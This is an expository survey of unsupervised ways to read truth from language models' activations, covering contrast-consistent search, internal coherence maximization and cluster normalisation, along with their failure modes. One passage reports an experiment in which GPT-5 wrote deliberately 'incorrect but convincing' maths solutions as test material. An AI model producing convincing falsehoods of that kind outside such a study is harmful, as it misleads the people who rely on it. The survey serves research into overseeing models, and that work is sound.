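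The task in the third experiment was to choose which of two topics a text was about, and nobody stated an opinion about that text. The prompt included three worked examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the text was about a company, with the explanation that she avoids saying "company" because she is an anti-capitalist. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means still answered correctly, and the effect did not appear with T5-FLAN-XXL.

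This experiment is harder to interpret than the first two. The texts in a contrast pair ended with 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"'. Taken literally, the true text is the one that reports what Alice would say, and those probes picked that one. So although they were wrong about the topic, it isn't clear that they were wrong about which text was true.

The fourth experiment changed only the wording of the prompt, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For Chinchilla, accuracy was higher when the prompt began with instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid myths, whether or not it attributed them to a "Professor Smith". The differences were less systematic for the other models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't matter to a method that detects what a model knows. But the instructions may change whether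 the model works out the answer at all, and Burns and colleagues had said that CCS needs a model that actively evaluates whether the text is true. Either way, a user who doesn't know the correct answers has no principled way to choose the prompt.

Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of theirs. Keeping only the best run might have made some of these failures rarer, but by the second theorem a probe for "Banana" can have as low a loss as a probe for the truth. Any advantage would have to come from the truth being easier for a linear probe to express.

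### Contrast pairs do most of the work

The fifth experiment compared the answers of CCS and PCA. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the consistency loss contributes little.

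They were following up an argument by Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*. Burns and colleagues had reported results for two simpler methods applied to the differences between paired activations, and Emmons calculated that these methods reached 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. He inferred that most of the performance came from the contrast pairs, because two texts that differ only in the final answer differ mainly in which one is true.

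The small remaining gap might not be due to the consistency loss either. CCS can shift the boundary between "yes" and "no" by adjusting the number b, while the simpler methods fixed the boundary at zero. Emmons suggested testing this with a measure that doesn't depend on where the boundary is.

PCA does not ignore consistency entirely, though. Let X and Y be the scores that some direction gives to the "Yes" and "No" texts. Because normalisation makes their averages zero, the variance of the difference is

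Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E is the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when scores are extreme, like the confidence part of the CCS loss. The last is large when the two texts in a pair get opposite scores, like the consistency part. PCA therefore prefers directions that are both confident and consistent, so its agreement with CCS doesn't show that consistency is useless. It does show that a general-purpose method, which nobody designed to find truth, has much the same preferences.

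Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, like the one PCA solves, and obtained similar accuracy on a range of datasets. Because an exact solution doesn't depend on random starting weights, it would remove the differences between runs that Farquhar and colleagues observed, but it would still be a probe for whichever feature happened to stand out.

### Probes trained on correct answers

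If consistency can't select the truth, the natural alternative is to give the probe some correct answers. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested both this approach and CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method finds the truth.

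For the other approach, they trained probes on thousands of statements labelled true or false, on subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, then tested them on scientific facts, a subject the probes hadn't been trained on. Depending on the layer, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. On negated scientific statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than chance. A probe that ignored negation would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right, so it would score about 18%. The actual probes seem to have partly ignored negation.

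Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general.

Correct labels solve one problem with CCS, because they determine which answer means "true". But they cover only a finite set of checked cases, and a feature can match all of them without being truth, just as "grue" matches "green" on every emerald examined so far. Training on more kinds of sentences would rule out more of these features. Farquhar and colleagues note that correct labels are hardest to get where a model knows more than people do.

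A later paper from the same project, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as a belief. The conditions come from decision theory, the formal theory of belief, and machine learning practice.

### Many explanations of the same network

Researchers could try to find out which feature a probe has picked by studying how the network computes it. This approach, *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to describe the algorithms inside neural networks. But its explanations can also be underdetermined, even when the network is tiny and every part of it can be inspected.

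Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR from simpler operations in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both a and b" and "a and not b, or b and not a". They tested in two ways whether the usual standards of evidence would identify one algorithm in one place.

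First, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they counted the interpretations of its neurons as logical operations that fitted all their activations. There were about 536 per circuit on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

The second approach starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate results. To test a match, researchers run the network on one input, replace those neurons' activations with their values from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is stronger evidence than behaviour alone because researchers intervene inside the network. But with only two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 matches that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

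As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the count, but only up to about four tasks. No network in these tests had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These numbers overstate how many genuine rivals there are. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network can contain two circuits that are each sufficient for the same output, and then "this circuit computes XOR" can be true of both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this *overdetermination* and recommends more targeted interventions to address it. The paper distinguishes it from *underspecification*, where several explanations merely fit the same data, and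 for that problem it recommends narrower limits on what counts as an explanation.

The paper also describes a useful test for probes. In one experiment, a randomly initialised language model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe was trained to classify each sentence's sentiment from its average activations. The probe did better than chance, although the model was untrained. Some of a probe's accuracy can therefore come from the words in the text, and comparing its accuracy with that of the same probe on a randomised network shows how much.

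Interventions settle some questions that behaviour leaves open. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that all learned to track with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. The researchers tried every set of hidden units to find the smallest one that carried this information reliably. Although the networks all gave the same answers, the smallest set had two units in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one.

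Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. They argue that evidence about a network identifies a class of explanations that researchers can't yet distinguish with the tests they have run, and that researchers should say what that class is. They also cite mathematical results which imply that no unsupervised method can recover the underlying variables without an additional assumption or source of information.

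One such source is data in which the concepts of interest change separately. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If the two always change together, a method can identify only their combination. Truth and expert opinion are hard for a probe to separate for the same reason. To tell them apart, we need questions on which the experts are wrong, and someone has to know which questions those are.

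## Internal coherence maximization: choosing the labels that best predict one another

Contrast-consistent search requires only that a statement and its negation get opposite labels, so it can settle on any feature that stands out in a model's activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which adds the much stronger requirement that the model should be able to predict each label from all the others.

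ICM works with *pretrained* models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. The user supplies unlabelled statements, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and ICM searches for the labelling D with the highest score

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

To calculate P, we hide one label, show the model all the other labeled statements, and take the logarithm of the probability it gives to the hidden label. P is the sum of these logarithms over all the statements. P is zero if the model predicts every label with certainty, and negative otherwise. I is the number of contradictions, counting each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. α sets the balance between P and I and is usually 50.

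With α = 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, about as much as a 4% fall in the probability of a single label. This penalty is light, and the search also repairs contradictions directly.

### A search over four statements

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
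4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are short programs that check whether code works. Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4. These rules leave four of the 16 possible labellings.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 50% to the labelling F T F T, 30% to "everything true", 7% to T F T F and 1% to each of the other 13. "Everything true" gets 30% because a language model that has seen only "True" in a prompt tends to predict "True" again.

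| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | Probability | 50 × P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F T F T | 50% | −4.0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| T T T T | 30% | −6.6 | 4 | −10.6 |
| T F T F | 7% | −26.7 | 0 | −26.7 |
| F T T F | 1% | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| T F F T | 1% | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |

In the top row, changing any one label gives a labelling with probability 1%. The model therefore predicts each label from the other three with probability 50/51, so P is 4 × ln(50/51), or −0.079.

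The logical rules exclude "everything true" but give no reason to prefer any of the other four rows. With 1,000 statements in 500 such pairs, the rules would leave 2⁵⁰⁰ labellings. Mutual prediction alone ranks "everything true" second, and would rank it top if its probability were swapped with that of F T F T. With the penalty for contradictions included, the scores would then be −8.0 for "everything true" and −6.6 for F T F T, so the penalty would put F T F T narrowly ahead.

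The model's expectations alone determine which of the consistent labellings ICM chooses. If the model gave 50% to T F T F and 7% to F T F T, ICM would label lying as more harmless than honesty and still satisfy every consistency rule.

Nobody can score every labelling of a long list, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. Label a few statements at random, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
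2. Pick a statement, usually an unlabelled one that a rule connects to a labelled one. Statements that already have labels can come up again.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in the light of the others.
4. If this causes a contradiction, compare the consistent ways to label the two statements involved and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T).

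The number T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. At the start, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 points, but after 1,000 steps the chance is only about 2%. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search leave a poor starting point.

In the example, suppose the search starts with a single random label, which wrongly calls statement 1 true.

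| Step | Labels | U |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 1 true | −42.2 |
| The model predicts "true" for statement 2 | 1 true, 2 true | −63.1 |
| One possible repair | 1 true, 2 false | −89.8 |
| The other possible repair, which ICM keeps | 1 false, 2 true | −27.8 |
| Add statement 3 | 1 false, 2 true, 3 false | −5.8 |
| Add statement 4 | 1 false, 2 true, 3 false, 4 true | −4.0 |

The repair changes the old label and keeps the new one. Without it, the algorithm would often reject a correct new label that contradicted earlier mistakes. This helps explain why accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong on one task.

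Without the logical rules, the search almost always gave every statement the same label when the task was to compare two responses. This rarely happened on a set of factual questions, where the results were only moderately worse than with the rules.

### Results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Meta's Llama 3 models. The models judged whether solutions to school maths problems were correct (GSM8K), whether answers to questions that invite misconceptions were true (TruthfulQA), which of two responses was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man had written. The researchers labelled a set of examples with ICM, used these examples to train or prompt the model, and measured its accuracy on new cases.

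| Source of the labels | Maths solutions | TruthfulQA | Response preference | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% | 80.5% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o, a commercial model | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% | not reported |

Without any examples, the pretrained models scored 48% on the maths solutions, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on response preference. ICM came within about a point of the accuracy reached with the benchmark's labels on three tasks and exceeded it on the fourth, response preference. Each benchmark label for that task was one person's opinion rather than a known truth, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority opinion better than training on individual opinions did.

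On the gender task, five hired annotators were about 60% accurate, much worse than the model. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that ICM can bring out abilities that human supervisors lack.

They also made label sets that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed mistakes. Prompts with these labels gave clearly worse results. Their explanation is that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, a high score indicates that fit, whether or not the understanding is right.

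For a larger test, the researchers used ICM to label the statement "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" true or false for 5,000 pairs of outputs. They trained a *reward model*, which scores responses, on these labels, then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet to get high scores from it. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels. The reward model that Anthropic uses for Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants equal scores on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code.

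The reward models were less evenly matched. With 5,000 examples and Claude 4 Sonnet, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. ICM did better in an earlier experiment with smaller models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, that an ICM-trained assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. In both experiments another model judged the assistants, so the results show which assistant that model preferred. People still chose the statement to be labelled, and Wen and colleagues say that ICM does not remove the need for such input.

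The researchers built one task on which ICM was bound to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and the researchers counted that poem as better. They told the labelling model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. The intended labelling is logically consistent, and a capable model could probably predict each label if it saw all the others in a prompt. But a model's ordinary idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so nothing leads the search towards that labelling.

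### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

A follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined which parts of ICM produce the gains. Using the same tasks, they measured how far a simpler method could close the accuracy gap between no examples and many correctly labelled examples. If accuracy were 50% without examples and 70% with correct ones, a method that reached 60% would close half the gap.

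Prompts whose examples had random labels recovered 53% to 93% of it. For response preference, a single example with a random label scored within one point of correctly labelled examples. Even with random labels, examples show the model what the task is about and what form the answer takes. But for the maths solutions, random labels reached only about 61%, while correct ones reached about 68%.

In the next method, *bootstrapping*, the model labels some statements without any examples, then uses those labels as examples when it labels others, and so on. Combined with logical rules, bootstrapping recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. When the model was trained on the labels instead of being given them in prompts, this combination recovered 91% to 99%, compared with 62% to 96% for the method based on random labels.

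None of these methods searches for the labels that best predict one another, though bootstrapping may improve mutual prediction indirectly, because each new label depends on earlier ones. The results make the elaborate search look much less important, and they weaken the case that the labels were right because they predicted one another well.

The results also show that training on a few thousand correct labels is an easy baseline to match, because it adds little to what these models can do once a prompt makes the task clear. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels gained about ten points. The simpler unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. The larger labeled sets probably taught the model something new, which a method that relies on the model's existing expectations can't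 do. They did not run ICM at this size, so we don't know how it would perform.

The TruthfulQA results have a more specific problem. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues report that it actually used the correct labels, requiring two answers to the same question to get the same label if their correct labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't.

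One TruthfulQA question is about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The benchmark gives London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same label, so the rule requires the model to accept all four or reject all four. If the model recognises one of them as wrong, it gets the others right too. For a question with seven candidate answers, the rule leaves two of the 128 possible labellings, so six of the seven bits come from the correct labels. ICM does almost as well on TruthfulQA without any rules, which suggests that this leak doesn't account for the whole result, but the 90.9% in the table is not a purely unsupervised score.

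Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code, although they confirmed the settings with its designers. They say other researchers had similar trouble. On response preference, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author's gender, it peaked near 65% and fell to about 60%. Someone with correct labels could have stopped the search at the peak, but an unsupervised method has none.

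Wen and colleagues, however, had doubted their own results. They repeated the runs, deleted the correct labels from the data files, and had one coauthor replicate the findings with separate code on another model. A later group that includes one of ICM's designers has also used ICM successfully. The method seems able to work, but its reliability when other researchers use it is in doubt.

The amount of computation the method needs is a further obstacle. Every score requires a separate prediction for each label assigned so far, so labelling 256 examples takes at least 32,000 predictions. That took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

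### Truth, or agreement with the model's expectations

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a general explanation of why methods like ICM and bootstrapping can improve a model without it being given correct answers. In their theory, a model takes the questions one at a time and assigns each answer a probability given the previous ones. The *coherence* of a set of answers is the sum of the logs of these probabilities. If the order of the questions makes no difference, this sum is the log probability of the whole set.

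In the four-statement example, the labelling F T F T has a coherence of log₂ 0.5, or −1 bit, and T F T F has −3.8 bits. Their shortest descriptions, in a code based on the model's probabilities, are therefore 1 bit and 3.8 bits long. Maximizing coherence is thus a form of the minimum description length principle, with the pretrained model as the prior.

ICM uses a related score, based on how well the model predicts each label from all the others, so it compares a labelling only with those that differ from it in one label. Suppose the 13 labellings with a probability of 1% were each a hundred times less probable. T F T F would then score −0.3 and F T F T −0.04, which is almost a tie, although the model would still give F T F T seven times the probability. When labels strongly predict one another, a labelling and its exact opposite can both score almost perfectly, and the result may depend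 on where the search began.

The first of Qiu and colleagues' two main results about accuracy is a variant of the guarantee for short descriptions, in which a labelling has a short description if the model finds it likely. If enough randomly chosen statements have been checked, such a labelling is probably about as accurate on the whole list as on the checked statements. This justifies trusting a coherent labelling that has also passed checks, but ICM uses no checks, and without them the theorem guarantees nothing.

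The other result is that, among methods that penalize long descriptions, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution the correct answers come from. Qiu and colleagues warn that the method with the best guarantee may not be the best in practice. They recommend pretrained models as priors because these have learned from the largest available sample. But that sample is what people have written, which resembles a sample of correct answers only where people mostly write the truth.

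They conjecture that coherence could work without any checks because the correct answers enter through pretraining. Optimizing coherence would then be equivalent to fitting the earlier training data as well. They support this with a heuristic argument.

They also consider the objection that the most coherent set of answers might be a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has already learned enough to assign most such theories a low probability. The method succeeds, they say, only if the truth is more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the model. Otherwise it may settle on answers that are coherent but false.

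That condition isn't sufficient. Suppose a model gives 50% to a false world-view, 30% to the true one and 1% to each of twenty others. The true one takes 1.7 bits to describe, fewer than the probability-weighted average of 2.3, so it meets the condition. Maximizing coherence still selects the false one, which takes one bit. The true world-view is selected only if the model already finds it the most probable as a whole.

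This leaves room for improvement. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which 30% of people have mayonnaise with both burgers and fries, and the rest have it with neither. Among the rest, half use mustard on burgers and half use another sauce. Independently, half use ketchup on fries and half use another sauce. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35%, but mayonnaise with both is the most likely pair, because every other pair has a probability of only 17.5%. Similarly, a model can answer a question wrongly in isolation but correctly when its answers have to fit together, because it then uses connections it had already learned.

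Qiu and colleagues argue from history that mistaken ideologies, such as the defence of slavery, came to light because they were incoherent with new observations and ideas. But those observations or ideas had to come first, as they did for the Steady State theory of the universe.

Their experiments give some support to a link between coherence and truth. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems, and others that it was told to make "incorrect but convincing". A much weaker model tended to assign higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it assessed each one separately, but it gave the honest ones higher coherence scores when it assessed solutions to related problems together. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, so the test provides little evidence about errors that a model makes consistently because it believes them.

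In another experiment, a model with about a billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems, using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% at the best setting. Individual runs peaked at an average of 46% before declining, and some drifted into narrow patterns that were coherent but inaccurate. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, which again requires some way to measure accuracy.

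They also applied the process to twelve science questions and four emotional ones, using Claude 3.5 Haiku. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". They call the example lightly cherry-picked, and they measured style rather than correctness. Still, the answers became more alike without any reason to think they were better.

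The clearest evidence that coherence expresses a point of view comes from opinions. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran ICM separately for different countries and American political groups to label how each would answer survey questions. With these labels as examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted each group's majority opinion on new questions as well as it did with real survey answers. Its accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with survey answers for the countries, and 81.9% and 81.0% for the political groups. It did about eight points worse with labels that were equally accurate but less coherent. Democrats and Republicans disagree on many questions, so one model can produce a different coherent set of labels for each, depending on which group the prompt names.

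The chosen labels also depend on the prompt and the model's expectations when the question is factual. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapping and similar methods can produce labels that follow political leaning even when the prompt asks about factual correctness.

ICM did badly for Nigeria, which Mahbub and colleagues attribute to a lack of good training data. They then fixed four labels from the survey, for questions on which ICM was least certain, and ran it again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than thirty points. The coherence score fell because the search could no longer always choose the labels that the model could predict best.

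## How many belief systems a language model represents, and which one is selected

A pretrained model can produce one coherent set of labels that reflects Democrats' views and another that reflects Republicans' views, and many other coherent sets are logically possible. But a model may represent only a handful of them in its activations. If so, researchers could list them all and would need little further information to pick the one that matches the truth.

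Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search (CCS), argued along these lines in 2022. Call a feature of a model's activations *truth-like* if it gives a statement and its negation opposite labels. His argument has four steps:

1. A model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. To predict text, it may help to register whether a claim is true and whether people would believe it. It rarely helps to register whether Bill Gates would believe it, unless the prompt mentions him.
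2. Researchers can list these features, for example by finding one probe with a low loss, then another whose answers are uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
3. One feature on the list is whether the statement is true, as far as the model can tell.
4. A few bits of information are enough to pick out that feature.

Burns expected that one to three bits would still be needed to choose a feature after the list was complete. He thought even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 features, would make little difference. Labelling 1,000 unconnected statements true or false takes 1,000 bits, so on this view nearly all the narrowing comes from the model's own representations.

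Burns also thought that those last few bits need not come from correct answers. Suppose the list has two entries, one for what people would say and one for what the model takes to be true. Researchers could ask questions on which people have no opinion. The feature for human opinion should then stay near 50%, while the other gives confident answers. A commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, and Burns replied that researchers can avoid such questions because they choose what to ask. The test works for a list of two, but on a longer list any other confident point of view would pass it too.

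The third step also needs an argument, because language models learn to predict text that people wrote. Burns imagined a prompt with a series of very hard questions, all answered correctly. A good enough predictor should continue with correct answers, which requires representing what they are. He thought it 75–80% likely that future models will represent truth in this way even where people don't know the answer, either on their own or after modest changes to prompts or training. Most of that probability was on the second possibility. Another commenter suspected that a model would predict text just as well by representing what generally accurate authors believe, including the mistakes they share.

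### Hundreds of viewpoints, or exponentially many

Soon after CCS appeared, Robert Huben wrote a critique doubting that a language model has only a few truth-like features. Language models are good at playing roles, so he expected them to capture much of the variety of human opinion. There might be hundreds of these features, including an anarcho-syndicalist's view and a bland liberal's, that disagree in complicated, overlapping ways, and most of them might be wrong. He allowed that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the rest, and wanted an experiment to check.

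Burns's argument could still work with hundreds of features, since nine bits are enough to tell 500 apart. Their overlap is a bigger problem, because it makes them hard to list with inaccurate probes. Suppose two features give different answers to 10% of questions, and a probe for either one matches it on 71% of questions, with independent errors. Two probes for the same feature would then disagree on about 41% of questions, and probes for the two different features on about 43%. Detecting that difference would take thousands of questions.

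Farquhar and colleagues showed in experiments that probes can follow the opinion of a fictional character, Alice. They expect a similar problem with methods other than CCS, because even more sophisticated searches for a model's knowledge will probably find "simulations" of what other people or characters know.

A commenter on Burns's argument suggested that the number of belief systems could be far larger than hundreds. Suppose a model gives each of four facts its own axis. A statement of the fact gets +1 on that axis, its negation gets −1, and both get 0 on the other axes. A linear probe assigns a weight to each axis. If every weight is +1 or −1, each statement and its negation get opposite scores, and multiplying all the weights by a large enough number brings the CCS loss arbitrarily close to zero. There are 2⁴ = 16 such probes, one for each way to label the four facts true or false, and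 with a thousand axes there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

This example also causes trouble for the plan of listing uncorrelated probes one after another. The search might return these four:

| Fact | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C | Probe D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | True | True | True | False |
| Paris is in France | True | True | False | True |
| Iron is a metal | True | False | True | True |
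| Seven is odd | False | True | True | True |

Any two of these probes agree on exactly half the facts, so they are uncorrelated. The space has only four dimensions, so no fifth probe is uncorrelated with all of them, and the search ends. Each probe is wrong about one fact, so the list doesn't include the probe that is right about all four facts.

The commenter did not expect real networks to store facts so tidily. A network might instead store them in groups, such as "things Democrats believe and Republicans don't", and represent truth as a particular combination of groups. A few hundred groups would still allow 2 to the power of a few hundred combinations.

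Someone replied that this was impossible, because the number of features a network can compute grows at most in proportion to its number of parameters. They used "feature" to mean an independent feature, of which the example has four, while the original commenter used it to mean a direction in which a probe would have a low loss, of which the example has 16. Both counts can be right, but the larger one matters for CCS because CCS searches over directions.

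Even with the larger count, selecting one combination may be feasible. Choosing among 2³⁰⁰ combinations takes 300 bits, which 300 correct labels could provide if each came from a different group. That is many more labels than Burns expected but far fewer than one per statement. Someone would have to know what the groups are and have a checkable statement in each. Any group without a checkable statement would remain undetermined.

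The same commenter proposed a way to avoid choosing among probes. To check a plan, one would look for the most consistent probe that labels it differently from obviously good plans, and reject the plan if such a probe exists. This would catch every bad plan that the model represents as bad, but it would also reject some good plans that are bad according to another coherent viewpoint. If all 16 probes in the example counted, at least one would label any given plan as bad, so every plan would be rejected. The proposal therefore depends on counting only salient or simple probes, and it is again unclear whether these include the right one.

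### What would settle the number

Researchers could measure much of this by training many probes on ordinary text, without planting a character or an extra word, keeping every probe with a low loss, and grouping the probes by their answers. If the number of groups levelled off at a few dozen as they trained more probes, that would support Burns. If new groups kept appearing, or larger models had many more of them, that would support his critics. A model's ability to give a Republican's answers when prompted to is weak evidence here, because Burns's claim was about features that a model represents without such a prompt.

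A short list of candidate belief systems is useful only if it includes the true one. Testing whether it does requires questions that the model can answer and most people get wrong, but whose answers the researchers know. Burns acknowledged that good tests of this kind were lacking, and that his group's results did not show that CCS could separate what a model represents as true from what people would say. The group's ten datasets consisted of questions people can answer, on which the two mostly coincide.

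### Finding a concept by its relations to others

If a statement and its negation are too weak a test, one natural response is to add more logical constraints. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team of six, proposed finding any concept in a model by writing down how it relates to other concepts, then searching for features related in the same way.

The idea resembles *Ramsification*, a method philosophers use to give meaning to a theory's new terms. For example, a small theory might consist of the sentences "Electrons have charge. Things with charge tickle you. Electrons cause lightning." We interpret "electron" and "charge" in whatever way makes these sentences come out as true as possible. Hänni noted that some convoluted interpretation will probably always fit, much as "grue" does, and suggested allowing only interpretations that correspond to features a trained network has learned.

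CCS is then a special case with two relations, consistency and confidence. Hänni suggested adding the rules of inference, so that a probe pays a penalty if it labels "p" and "if p then q" true and "q" false. One could also require the scores to behave like probabilities. For any statements p and q,

P(p) = P(p and q) + P(p and not-q).

If a probe gives 0.7 to "the tower is over 100 metres tall", its scores for "over 100 metres tall and built before 1900" and "over 100 metres tall and not built before 1900" must add up to 0.7.

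Ordinary language complicates this, because a model may not process "if p then q" the way a logician would. It might treat "Suppose that p. Then q." as a conditional, as a claim that both p and q are true, or as a claim about q given p, and each of these follows a different rule. Hänni therefore suggested starting with simple combinations of sentences such as "The height of this building is between 100 and 200 metres".

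The extra relations would eliminate some wrong probes. Suppose a probe is right about cats and wrong about Paris, and the network represents "Cats are mammals and Paris is in France" as true. If the probe picks up that representation, it labels the combined sentence true but "Paris is in France" false, which is inconsistent. Detecting this mistake depends on how the network represents the combined sentence, as well as on logic. The relations would not eliminate a probe that tracks the opinions of a fully worked-out character, because those opinions are consistent. The approach would work best if models put less computation into keeping simulated characters consistent than into keeping track of what is true, just as people find it harder to lie consistently than to be honest. This is plausible for characters who appear in a single prompt, but less so for ideologies that are widespread in the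 training data.

Searching for a model's preferences has the same weakness. The standard axioms of rational choice require, for example, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Hänni noted that comparing options by the expected value of *any* quantity satisfies these axioms, so the search might find a ranking by expected money or expected rainfall.

Hänni presented this as a framework with a list of suggested experiments, none of which the team had yet run. Hänni also observed, in connection with the count of bits, that each correct label is a relation the feature has to satisfy, so methods with and without labels lie on a scale according to how many conditions they need. A concept that a few conditions can identify must already be prominent in the model, whereas one that needs thousands of labels may not be.

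### Normalising within clusters

Another kind of fix removes distracting features before training a probe. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) starts from the experiment in which half the prompts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed". The usual normalisation subtracts the average of the "positive" texts from each "positive" text, and does the same for the "negative" texts. This fails to remove a feature that depends on the combination of the answer and the extra word. Suppose such a feature is +1 for "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed" and −1 for the other two combinations. Both averages are then zero, so subtracting them changes nothing.

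Cluster normalisation has three steps:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. One text of the pair is true and the other false, so the difference between true and false largely cancels, and so does the difference between the two answers. What the texts share, such as the word "Banana", remains.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with a standard algorithm.
3. Normalise the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster.

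| Text | Combined feature | After the usual normalisation | After cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Within the "Banana" cluster, all the "positive" texts have the same score for the distraction, so subtracting their average removes it. The difference between true and false texts remains because about half the "positive" texts in the cluster are true and half are false. If a cluster contained only favourable reviews, the procedure would remove the truth too. The method therefore needs the correct answers to be roughly balanced within every cluster, not only overall.

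With the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, the gains were large in three of four comparisons:

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component analysis | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component analysis | 68% | 69% | 85% |

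Cluster normalisation consistently helped in the random-word tests across six models. The distractions were weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes fell to about chance when the prompt included Alice's opinion, but only a few adopted that opinion. Laurito and colleagues also tried to reproduce the experiment in which Alice avoids saying "company", but failed on all three models they tested.

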